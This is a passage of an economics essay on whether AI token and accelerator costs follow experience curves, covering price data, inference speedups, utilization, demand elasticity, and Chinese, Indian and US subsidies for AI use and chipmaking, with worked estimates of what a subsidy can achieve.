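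Better output data would still not separate the effect of experience from that of research, because output and prices have both followed steady trends. Research alone, lowering prices by 71 percent a year, would produce the same 21 percent learning rate. Growth on OpenRouter was uneven, which offers a test in principle. If experience drove prices with a learning rate of 23 percent, the quality-adjusted price should have fallen by 54 percent in the first half of 2025, when cumulative volume grew almost eightfold, and by 37 percent in the second half, when it grew 3.4-fold. If time alone drove prices, they should have fallen by 46 percent in both halves. The differences between these predictions are small enough that one popular new model could easily hide them.

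### The price of a model that stays the same

A fairer test of whether companies learn by running AI models is to follow one model that stays the same, as with the car plant whose defects fell during a year of unchanged production.

Prices in Zhang and colleagues' index of unchanged models fell 14 percent a year, which gives a learning rate of only about 3 percent for the same growth in volume. When models are weighted by sales, prices rose by about 2 percent per doubling of volume. Better hardware alone would have let hosts cut prices by about 23 percent a year, so sellers of existing models did not pass on all the savings from new chips, let alone any from experience.

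Prices may not reflect falling costs, however. Developers of closed models rarely change a list price after launch, even when their costs change. Prices for open-weight models should follow costs more closely because several hosts compete to run the same weights. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of open-weight models changed their prices in 5.5 percent of weeks, compared with 1.8 percent for closed models, and that prices tended to fall.

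The later data are less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that increases made up a quarter of price changes in archived OpenRouter listings in 2024 and nearly half in 2026. The typical cut in 2026 was about 17 percent, and the typical increase was about 28 percent. Some of these changes occurred only because OpenRouter switched a model from one host to another, so they are weak evidence of any single host's costs.

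Prices also differ between hosts that run identical weights, typically by about threefold according to Zhang and colleagues. The developer of an open-weight model usually charges more than outside hosts do, at a median of 3.7 times the cheapest host's price. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charge more, which explains some of the spread, but the remaining differences were still larger than they expected. A host may be cheap because it has learned to run a model well, because it runs the model slowly or because it is losing money to attract customers, and it is impossible to tell which from prices alone.

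### Faster software on the same chips

Measurements of speed avoid the problem of margins. For a host, the chip cost of a million tokens is

cost = P / (0.0036 · s · u)

where P is the cost of a chip per hour, s is the number of tokens it produces per second when fully loaded and u is its utilization, the share of that capacity in use. (The 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.) Better software raises s. More customers raise u, and they can also raise s by letting the chip handle requests together.

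MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how fast companies' systems run a set of standard models. Nvidia reported in September 2025 that its Blackwell Ultra chips ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at 5,842 tokens per second per chip in the "offline" test, in which the system receives all its requests at once. By April 2026 the same chips ran the model at 9,821 tokens per second, or 1.7 times as fast, according to index.vn's *NVIDIA leads rivals by 9x in MLPerf Inference v6.0 AI benchmark*. The test keeps the chips equally busy in every round, so this gain did not come from extra customers. If a chip costs $4 an hour, the cost of a million tokens falls from $0.19 to $0.11.

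Nvidia reported that new software had made the same chips up to 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 in about seven months. On Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the chips became 1.5 times as fast in the "server" test, in which requests arrive one after another and need quick answers, and 1.2 times as fast in the offline test. Intel reported up to 1.18 times the speed from new software on an unchanged chip, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Nvidia's gains were largest on DeepSeek-R1, which it had first submitted only one MLPerf round earlier, when its engineers had had little time to tune the software. Large early gains fit a learning curve, but they also occur when a research team starts on a new problem.

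Over longer periods, new chips have contributed more. In MLPerf's September 2025 round, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip ran DeepSeek-R1 4.7 times as fast as its earlier H200 in the offline test, although MLPerf had not verified the H200 result. The Blackwell Ultra costs more, so the gain per dollar is less than 4.7-fold.

Some of the improvement came from faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. An engineer can write and test a better kernel on a handful of machines. Under the rule Kavlak and colleagues applied to solar panels, this would count as research, unless the engineers found the improvement by running the model for customers day after day. Nvidia's and MLPerf's figures don't show how the engineers found it.

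Engineering that makes AI models run faster is worth more to companies with larger sales. A 1.2-fold speedup saves about $1.7 million a year for a company that spends $10 million on chips, and about $170 million for one that spends $1 billion. The second company can afford a much larger engineering team, so demand for tokens can lower costs by funding research, as demand for solar panels did.

Some of what engineers learn also spreads quickly. Many hosts run models with vLLM, a free, open-source program for serving models. Red Hat, a software company that contributes to vLLM, reported that the program on an older B200 chip beat the best result on the newer B300 by 50 percent in the server test for one model. A new host can download the same program. This weakens any link between a host's own output and its costs, and a government that paid one host to improve the software would also lower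 costs for that host's rivals, including foreign ones. Public money is also less needed, because companies that sell chips or support services already have reason to fund free software that helps customers use their products.

### Fuller machines

Serving more customers lowers the cost per token without any new software. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. Batching, which means processing many requests at once, lets each read serve all of them.

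*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes tests in which the team behind WiNGPT, a medical language model, cut serving costs 2.6-fold by handling 48 requests at a time instead of 8 on the same type of chip. The savings from adding requests shrink as the load grows. These results would look like an experience curve with costs falling 31 percent for each doubling of output, even though none of the drop came from learning.

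Batching lowers the cost per token as a host grows, but a modest host can probably get most of the savings. At the speed Nvidia reached in April 2026, one rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips would produce about 61 billion tokens a day. China's daily use of 500 trillion tokens would need more than 8,000 such racks. A host that already keeps hundreds of racks busy with one model saves little more from batching when it adds customers. It may still gain from customers whose busy hours differ, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a working one. At $4 an hour and the September 2025 speed, a million tokens cost $0.19 on a chip that is always busy and $0.38 on one busy half the time.

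Utilization may also explain why prices of older models sometimes rise. Most customers move to newer models within months, so a host that still offers an old model has to spread the cost of its machines over fewer tokens. *The Price of Progress* found that some prices rose when cheap hosts stopped offering a model, which is consistent with those hosts no longer having enough customers to keep a machine busy.

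### How much of the growth came from lower prices

Cheaper tokens also attract customers, so falling prices cause part of the growth in output. The size of that part depends on the price elasticity of demand.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models on OpenRouter. A simple comparison of prices and sales gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this understates how much customers care about price, because better models tend to cost more and sell more. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, and allowing for lasting differences between hosts, raised the estimate to 1.11.

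This estimate is probably too high for the market as a whole, because it counts a customer's move from one host of a model to a cheaper one as extra demand, even though total use stays the same. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total use responds to price much less than this in the short run. Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of how a model's sales respond to its own price is lower still, about 0.7. But it compares different models, so it is too low if expensive models have advantages that aren't in the data.

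With an elasticity of 1.11, a 3.4-fold yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price would raise use about fourfold a year. Use of OpenRouter grew 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, lower prices would explain a little under 40 percent of that growth, and better models, new uses and new customers the rest. If prices fell tenfold a year instead, they would explain about 70 percent.

Reverse causation could still be stronger over several years, because companies take time to rebuild their products around cheap tokens. Demirer and colleagues note that short-run estimates miss this effect. The long-run elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.9 for lower prices to explain all the growth on OpenRouter, or about 1.6 if prices fell tenfold a year.

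The naive learning rate of 21 percent would not be credible even if the elasticity were low, because in Nordhaus's model the true rate depends on how much of the yearly price fall would have happened without extra output. At OpenRouter's rate of growth, the learning rate for tokens would be about 19 percent if experience produced all of the threefold yearly gain that *The Price of Progress* attributes to algorithms, and zero if the gain came entirely from research that would have happened anyway.

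## Government subsidies for AI use and AI hardware

Governments now subsidize every stage of AI production, from making chips to running models. Each kind of subsidy gives production experience to a different producer. China subsidizes the widest range of stages, and its cities have gone furthest in paying for AI use.

### Vouchers for computing and tokens

Chinese cities mostly subsidize AI use with vouchers. A computing voucher refunds part of what a company pays to rent accelerators, and a model or token voucher refunds part of what it pays to use somebody else's model. In July 2025, Shanghai budgeted 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for computing vouchers and 300 million yuan for model vouchers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Beijing's rates depend on the project. According to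 Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*, a research institute working on robotics can recover up to half of its rental costs, while a company with a newly registered model can recover at most a tenth.

Since July 2026, an online platform in Beijing's E-Town development zone has deducted up to 65 percent from the price of model services at purchase, so companies no longer have to apply and wait, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Smaller places are also competing for businesses. Huxiu's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026) reports that local governments that used to attract businesses with cheap land and tax breaks now use computing. Chen (2026), in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*, lists schemes in Guangzhou and Yangzhou, and Lian (2026) describes one in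 Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia.

| Place | What the voucher covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Renting accelerators | Up to 30%; budget of 600 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Using models | Up to 50%, at most 5 million yuan; budget of 300 million |
| Beijing | Renting accelerators | Up to 10–50%, at most 0.3–30 million yuan, depending on the project |
| Beijing E-Town | Using models | Up to 65% |
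| Guiyang | Renting accelerators | Up to 30%; budget of 140 million yuan |
| Wuhan | Renting accelerators | Budget of 100 million yuan |
| Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan | Using tokens | Budget of 10 million yuan a year |
| Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou | Running models or improving their training | Up to 50%, at most 1.5 million yuan a year |
| Yangzhou | Using tokens | At most 500,000 yuan a year; budget of 10 million a year |
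| Hohhot | Renting accelerators and using models | Budgets of 50 million and 20 million yuan a year |

The budgets in the table add up to about 1.2 billion yuan. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made capital investments of 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 (China Securities Journal, 2026), or 1.2 billion every three and a half days.

Caps on each company's subsidy further limit how much extra use the vouchers can create. A Beijing company with a large industrial AI project can recover 20 percent of its rental costs, up to 5 million yuan, and must sign contracts worth at least 20 million to qualify. It reaches the cap at 25 million, so a company that spends 100 million recovers only 5 percent of its bill and gets no subsidy for renting more. Beijing also pays in arrears. The 2026 vouchers cover computing that companies used between September 2025 and March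 2026, so they could have increased use only if companies had counted on getting them.

Some businesses and universities in China give away AI tokens. A café in a Wuhan technology park gave a customer 200,000 tokens, which Huxiu valued at $0.50 to $1.50, with a cup of coffee. The University of Science and Technology of China, a public university in Hefei, offers every student and staff member 100 million tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026).

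National targets encourage local officials to spend. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which set a goal of more than 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Local governments are developing their token policies partly to carry out these guidelines, according to People's Daily. Officials can meet such a target by getting many companies to use a little AI, which would add much less to token output than getting a few companies to use a lot. China Daily's *China explores token banks for SMEs* (2026) describes a separate national plan to give small companies cheap computing by 2028, through vouchers and a service that matches them to under-used data centers.

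India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The government pays up to 40 percent of what start-ups and researchers spend on renting accelerators from private data centers. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 accelerators at an average of roughly 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour. Most were Nvidia's, so the production experience went mainly to Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, which already had a great deal of it. The Indian companies that run the data centers may learn more than those suppliers do.

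### Cheap electricity for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Data centers with Nvidia chips did not qualify. Chinese accelerators needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens, and technology companies had complained about the cost.

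Suppose a job takes 100 kilowatt-hours on an H20 and 140 on a Chinese chip, and electricity costs 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Without the discount, powering the job costs 80 yuan on the H20 and 112 yuan on the Chinese chip. If only the Chinese chip gets a 50% discount, powering the job on it costs 56 yuan.

This works like a local-content rule, which makes a subsidy conditional on buying local products. From 2009, the Canadian province of Ontario paid high prices for solar electricity, but only if a minimum share of each project's equipment and labor came from Ontario. The World Trade Organization ruled against this condition in 2013. The money went to the owners of the solar panels, but it also gave local factories customers who might otherwise have bought cheaper imports. The Chinese discounts likewise go to data-center operators but bring orders, and therefore production experience, to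 Huawei and its competitors. Operators bear part of the cost by using less efficient chips, and chipmakers can keep part of the subsidy by charging more than they could if they competed with Nvidia on equal terms.

The electricity discounts are small compared with the price of the chips. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but its share of total costs is far lower once the accelerators are included. If an accelerator and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts all year, halving a price of 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour saves about 5,300 yuan a year, or 26,000 over five years, which is about a tenth of what Huawei charges for an Ascend 950DT. Huawei raised the price of that chip by more than 40,000 yuan in 2026, which is more than the discount would save over five years.

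Other rules favor domestic chips more strongly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the national government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese accelerators. After the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200, China limited imports of the chip to favor its own industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Beijing's vouchers exclude equipment that national authorities consider insecure or advise against using. Shanghai seems less strict. Sample forms in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) list rentals of Nvidia's A100 and H100 next to Huawei's Ascend 910B.

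### Chip factories and state investors

China supports chip factories mainly by investing in them. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, started with 138.7 billion yuan and received another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of about $98 billion, according to Leia Wang. It has invested in SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and makers of chip equipment and materials. In January 2025 the government added a 60 billion yuan fund for young AI companies, and within a year it added a 100 billion yuan fund for start-ups in AI, chips and other priority industries.

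These belong to a system of government guidance funds, which had 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments by the end of 2024. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to companies related to AI. The Next Web (2026) gives the total as $184 billion over two decades. The state owns shares that it can sell, so the subsidy is only what it gives up by accepting a lower return or a higher risk than a private investor would. Nobody can observe that amount directly.

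State investors can also be impatient. Wang found that funds with nominal horizons of 15 to 20 years often demand returns within three to five, because local officials change posts that often and private managers run many of the funds. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture deals let investors force the company to buy back their stake if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a deadline. This pressure favors companies that can show quick growth, such as those selling tokens, over chipmakers that need years of production to raise their yields.

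The United States relies on grants and tax credits. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to support factories. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35 percent from 2026. The government promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its factories in Arizona. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded as grants.

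Subsidies for building a factory lower the fixed cost of each wafer. A busy new factory adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, and a 35 percent tax credit would cut that by about $2,300 regardless of how much the factory learns. If the credit only persuades a company to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan, it adds nothing to the world's cumulative output, and the company may lose some of the knowledge it built up in Taiwan.

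| What governments pay for | Examples | Cost that falls first | Who gains production experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using models | Shanghai, Beijing E-Town | The user's token bill | Companies that run models |
| Renting accelerators | Guiyang, Beijing, India | The developer's computing bill | Data-center operators |
| Electricity for domestic chips | Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia | The data center's power bill | Domestic chipmakers |
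| Building chip factories | Big Fund, CHIPS Act | The fixed cost of each wafer | Foundries and memory makers |
| Shares in start-ups | China's AI fund | The cost of raising money | Whatever the start-up makes |

### Take-up and idle data centers

In *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上*, written for the state magazine Outlook Weekly, Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) report on visits to cities around Shanghai. One manufacturing city with little need for computing introduced vouchers because its neighbors had, and could not give them all away. In another place, local demand was less than a third of the capacity of a large new computing center.

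A manager at a state-owned company told Wang and colleagues that the company had to supply computing at the low prices the local government wanted to offer because private firms had refused. The government subsidized the customers but not the computing center, which covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. The company was in effect paying a second subsidy that was not included in any voucher budget.

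Huxiu blames poor design for some of the trouble. Many AI companies spend more on tokens than on renting accelerators but receive computing vouchers, which they cannot use. Jiang'an requires applicants to have 5 million yuan in revenue or 20 employees, which shuts out most teams of fewer than ten people. Many vouchers work only on a local platform, and adapting software to it can cost more than the voucher saves. Local auditors have also warned that companies could inflate their token use to collect subsidies. Official statistics would count the inflated use as output, making any experience curve fitted to those statistics less reliable.

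Vouchers can also draw companies from one city to another without adding to national AI use. A chip-design software company moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026, but its vice-president told Wang and colleagues that business opportunities had mattered more than computing subsidies.

China has both idle data centers and a shortage of computing power. Leia Wang writes that many data centers have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity since the 2023 boom, and that developers have abandoned more than 100 projects. Yet Tencent's capital investment rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough accelerators. Several mismatches explain this. Data centers in the west have cheap power but are too far from most customers for services that need a quick response. Much of the demand comes in small, scattered requests, while large training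 runs need thousands of chips in one place. Popular software also runs poorly on some Chinese chips.

Connecting the data centers may help. A vice-president at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon said in *织就算力一张网* (2026) that a national computing network had raised use of its resources from under 50 percent to full load. The figure comes from a supplier that helps run the network, but if it is even roughly right, better scheduling doubled output without new chips.

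Chipmakers gain production experience from every accelerator they sell, even if it then sits idle. But a data center operator with idle accelerators learns little about running models and has a high cost per hour of work. An accelerator that costs $4 an hour and is busy a quarter of the time costs $16 per hour of work, or $11.20 after a 30 percent subsidy. An extra token from an idle machine, however, costs little more than the electricity to produce it, so vouchers for AI use may be a better use of public money at an empty data center than at a busy one.

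Sales of Chinese accelerators have grown, but subsidies for buyers probably explain little of this growth, since Huawei has been unable to meet the demand it already has. When cities first planned computing vouchers, an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* warned that they would help companies with cost but not with the chip shortage. When supply is fixed, a subsidy for one buyer mostly diverts chips from another or raises the price for both. Funding for factories, memory and packaging could increase output, though the increase would take years.

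Vouchers also cannot explain much of the growth in AI use. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025, but most of the vouchers in the table date from 2026. Use has more than quintupled since then. Vouchers may have contributed to that, but no study appears to compare companies with and without them, as Banares-Sanchez and colleagues did for cities with and without solar subsidies.

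The closest evidence is a study of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme to build data centers in western provinces. In *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) used data on listed companies from 2014 to 2023 and found that the programme led companies, especially large ones, to make more use of data. They measured data use by having language models analyze the companies' annual reports, so some of the effect may reflect a change in what managers chose to write about.

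Cities already have the data for a better study. Shanghai asks applicants for a log of every job, including the type and number of accelerators and the start and end times to the second. A city with an entry threshold, such as Jiang'an's 20 employees, could compare computing use at companies just above and just below it.

### How large are China's subsidies?

An OECD (2026) database published in June covers subsidies to 525 of the world's largest industrial companies from 2005 to 2024. These companies received $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of their revenue. Chinese companies had received three to eight times as much support as companies in OECD countries, depending on the region. The OECD estimates that subsidies explain about 60 percent of the global market share that expanding Chinese companies gained, compared with 22 percent for expanding companies worldwide. Chinese chipmakers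 have received subsidies worth more than 8 percent of their revenue in recent years, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

Zhu He and Guo Kai of CF40, a think tank in Beijing, rejected these conclusions in a reply that Jia and Wang (2026) published in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. Using the annual reports of more than 5,300 companies listed in mainland China, Zhu and Guo found that government subsidies to these companies peaked at 227 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 176 billion in 2025, or 0.3 percent of their revenue. About a third went to the "new economy", Zhu and Guo's term for research-intensive industries such as chips, batteries and electric cars. Three older industries (construction, utilities and transport) took on half of all new debt, so the new economy cannot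 have been the main beneficiary of cheap loans.

Much of the disagreement is about those loans. The OECD counts a loan as subsidized if its interest rate is below the market rate. Zhu and Guo object that the OECD estimates the market rate by adding a risk charge to China's Loan Prime Rate, which is already close to an average rate. In March 2026, 49 percent of new loans had interest rates below the Loan Prime Rate. Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, compared benchmarks using data on 147 large Chinese companies. The estimated loan subsidy was 5.7 times as large with the Loan Prime Rate as with the interbank lending rate, and 16.7 times as large as with the government bond yield.

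Li warns that the OECD's own figures would not necessarily shrink by the same factors, but applying those factors gives a rough idea of how much the totals could change. In 2024 large Chinese companies received subsidies worth 3.1 percent of revenue, of which cheap loans made up 1.7 points. Dividing the loan portion by 5.7 would reduce the total to 1.7 percent, and dividing it by 16.7 would reduce the total to 1.5 percent. The OECD's figures for 2024 are 1.2 percent in North America and 0.5 percent in Europe. China's rate would still be the highest, but only a little above North America's.

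Zhu and Guo also argue that subsidies did not create these industries, because companies grew fastest while their subsidies were shrinking. At SMIC, subsidies fell from more than 300 percent of net profit in 2018 to 22 percent in 2025. But the same pattern would appear if subsidies had helped companies learn, because a company needs less help as experience lowers its costs. The decline shows that SMIC now relies less on subsidies, but not that it could have got this far without them.

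Both sides also leave out the main form of support for Chinese AI, the state's purchases of shares. The OECD counts grants, tax concessions and cheap loans, but not these purchases. Zhu and Guo treat the new economy's reliance on selling shares as a sign of market financing, although the Big Fund is a large shareholder in the chip industry and state money made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Leia Wang. Neither side covers the vouchers that cities give to AI users.

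The OECD found that subsidies raised companies' market share without significant gains in productivity or profits. If public money regularly pushed companies down a learning curve, their productivity should have risen. But many of the 15 industries in the OECD's database, such as steel and aluminum, are old ones where companies have little left to learn. And if competitors copied what subsidized companies learned, comparing the two groups would not show the gain.

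### The argument over overcapacity

In Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China's AI benefits because the country builds more than it can sell. Zhang explains that local officials earn promotion by meeting investment and output targets, so provinces build competing factories, prices fall and people buy more of the products. More than 60 percent of the electric cars sold in China now have driver-assistance features, often at no extra charge, and every assisted mile produces data to improve the software. Zhang makes the same case for drones and industrial robots. The leading drone maker, DJI, has cut its Chinese prices by more than 20 percent, and Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total.

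This differs from learning by doing. The savings from making cars come first, and the AI then improves because customers use the cars. The evidence for cheap hardware and wide adoption is good, but Zhang gives no measure of how much the extra miles have improved the driving software, or how quickly the value of another million miles declines.

The argument is weaker for language models. Overcapacity did contribute to a price war in that market, and Leia Wang reports that models on China's public clouds processed 537 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. But an idle data center collects no customer data, and the advanced accelerators that everything else depends on are scarce.

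Di Guo and Chenggang Xu (2026), both at Stanford, argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that overcapacity holds China back. Industrial revolutions need customers who can pay for one innovation after another, they write, but China's economy suffers from weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. They put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Chinese models had 10 to 150 million monthly users each, who often paid little or nothing, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Chinese developers earn less because their prices are low, and collect less data because many people download the models and run them elsewhere.

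Events since January 2026 have weakened the claim about demand. China's token use more than tripled between March and June, and in February Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for the first time. Deflation also eased in 2026, although the price recovery was not yet secure, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *2026中国宏观经济形势分析与预测年中报告* (2026). Guo and Xu's points about computing power and revenue have held up better. Tencent has had trouble buying accelerators, and tokens that companies give away or sell at a loss bring in no money for research.

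Zhang's argument is plausible for cars, drones and ordinary data centers, because China can make more of them than its customers need. But China cannot make enough advanced accelerators or high-bandwidth memory, so subsidizing users in those markets adds to the number of buyers waiting.

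## How far a subsidy can move the cost of AI

Chinese cities have budgeted less than $200 million in total for AI vouchers, while the Big Fund for chips has received about $98 billion. An experience curve can be used to estimate how much either sum would lower the cost of AI hardware. The estimate depends mostly on how much hardware the industry has already produced.

Let X be cumulative output so far, S the extra output that a subsidy brings about and L the learning rate. Then

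extra doublings = log₂(1 + S/X)

fall in unit cost = 1 − (1 − L)^(extra doublings)

S includes only output that would not have happened without the subsidy.

### Fifty billion dollars on two curves

Nobody publishes complete figures for the world's output of AI hardware, so this calculation uses spending instead. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The total is about $740 billion for 2026 and $1,150 billion for the two years.

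If X is $1,150 billion, another $50 billion adds 0.06 doublings. At a learning rate of 22 percent, the figure Goldberg and colleagues estimated for chip foundries, the cost falls by 1 − 0.78^0.06, or about 1.5 percent.

Private spending moves AI much further down the same curve. The increase from $410 billion to $1,150 billion is one and a half doublings, enough to lower the cost by 31 percent without any subsidy. Fitzgerald (2026) thinks in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. At that pace they would spend $50 billion every 18 days, so the subsidy would bring each future cost reduction forward by about 18 days.

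Now suppose that a country learns nothing from foreign producers and that its own chipmakers have sold only $10 billion worth of accelerators. An extra $50 billion multiplies cumulative output by six, or 2.6 doublings, and the cost falls by 47 percent.

The national industry gains more because it starts with much less cumulative output. If both industries had followed the same curve from the same initial cost, the country's accelerators would cost 5.5 times as much as the world's before the subsidy and 2.9 times as much after it. If every yuan bought extra output, the city vouchers would lower costs by about 0.6 percent on the national curve and by less than 0.01 percent on the worldwide curve.

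### What counts as past output

Two years of spending is an arbitrary base. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, which would make the subsidy matter even less. But much of that money did not buy AI chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) expected about three-quarters of the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending to go to AI and the rest to traditional cloud services. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking and 35 percent on data centers, whose construction adds nothing to chip factories' experience.

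New chip generations also restart part of the curve, because experience with one carries over only partly to the next. If only recent chips count, the base is much smaller. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) lists data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $89.0 billion the quarter before.

| What counts as past output | Base | Extra doublings from $50 billion | Fall in cost |
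|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, all years | $2,000 billion | 0.04 | 0.9% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2025–26 | $1,150 billion | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Same, servers and networking only (at Alphabet's share) | $750 billion | 0.09 | 2.3% |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue, last two quarters | $197 billion | 0.33 | 7.8% |
| Closed national industry | $10 billion | 2.6 | 47% |

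Using dollars instead of units also distorts the result, because a dollar buys more units as the cost falls. If costs have followed Wright's law from the start and buyers pay exactly what production costs, total spending E after x units is

E = C₁ · x^(1−b) / (1 − b)

At a learning rate of 22 percent, b is about 0.36. Multiplying total spending by six then multiplies output by about 16, so the national industry's cost falls by 63 percent instead of 47. On the worldwide curve, cost falls by 2.4 percent instead of 1.5. These corrections make the subsidy look more effective, but they disappear if extra spending raises prices, as it has recently.

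### Learning rates and spillovers

Goldberg and colleagues estimate lower learning rates, 12.4 and 4.5 percent, when they count fewer sources of experience. At those rates, $50 billion would lower the national industry's cost by 29 and 11 percent, respectively, but would lower the cost on the worldwide curve by 0.8 and 0.3 percent. Even at a learning rate of 30 percent, the cost would fall by only 2.2 percent on the worldwide curve, compared with 60 percent for the national industry.

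In the national case, spillovers from foreign output matter more than the learning rate. If each dollar of foreign output adds as much experience as 14 cents of domestic output, roughly the share Goldberg and colleagues estimated for wafers, the country starts with the equivalent of $169 billion of experience, including $10 billion from its own output. The subsidy raises the total to $219 billion, and the cost falls by 9 percent. If each dollar of foreign output added as much experience as 1 cent of domestic output, the cost would fall by 35 percent.

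A country that can learn from abroad also needs the subsidy less. With $169 billion of experience instead of $10 billion, its costs would already be 64 percent lower, while a $50 billion subsidy cuts the closed industry's costs by only 47 percent.

Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies decide whether to share what they know, through foreign factories, joint research and licenses, and can cut a country off. Export controls push China toward being cut off, though Chinese foundries still have foreign-made machines and engineers trained on them. An industry that gets some of its knowledge from abroad can also appear to learn quickly by itself. The International Energy Agency's handbook *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) suggests that the learning rate for solar power in the European Union seemed unusually high partly because Europe started late and imported experience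 from the United States and Japan. It warns that such rates do not last.

### The learning investment

A government backing domestic chips needs to know how much it will cost to catch up. The IEA handbook calls this the learning investment, meaning the extra cost of a new technology compared with an established one, added up over every unit until the two cost the same:

learning investment = ∫ [C(x) − P(x)] dx

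C is the cost of the new technology and P is the price of its rival. The integral runs from current cumulative output to the output at which C equals P. Buyers, producers and the government can share the bill, and a company may pay part of it in the hope of later profits.

The handbook estimated in 2000 that, at a learning rate of 20 percent, solar panels would need another $60 billion to compete with fossil fuels. The estimate was $40 billion at 22 percent and $120 billion at 18 percent, so a four-point drop in the learning rate tripled it.

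For AI, suppose a country has made 500,000 accelerators and each now costs $20,000 to make. A foreign rival sells an equally capable accelerator for $10,000, its current production cost. At a learning rate of 22 percent, the country's cumulative production must double 2.8 times to halve the cost of each chip. If the rival's cost and price don't change, the country buys about 3 million more accelerators before its own cost falls to $10,000, spending $38 billion. The learning investment is the $9 billion it would have saved by buying foreign chips.

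But the rival's cost will also fall. The table assumes a decline of 22 percent a year, close to the recent pace for AI computing as a whole.

| Rival's cost | National cumulative output | Time to match the rival | Spending on national chips | Learning investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Quadruples each year | 1.4 years | $38 billion | $9 billion |
| Falls 22% a year | Quadruples each year | 2.8 years | $171 billion | $31 billion |
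| Falls 22% a year | Triples each year | 4.8 years | $434 billion | $68 billion |
| Falls 22% a year | Doubles each year | Never | – | – |

If national output only doubles each year, both costs fall by 22 percent a year and the national chip stays twice as expensive. Faster growth closes the gap sooner and lowers the total bill, which is an argument for a short, large programme over a long, small one.

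The result is sensitive to the learning rate. At 12.4 percent, the national chip would need more than 40 years to close the gap even if its output quadrupled every year, so in practice it would never catch up. Research could help by improving the chip's design, which this calculation leaves out.

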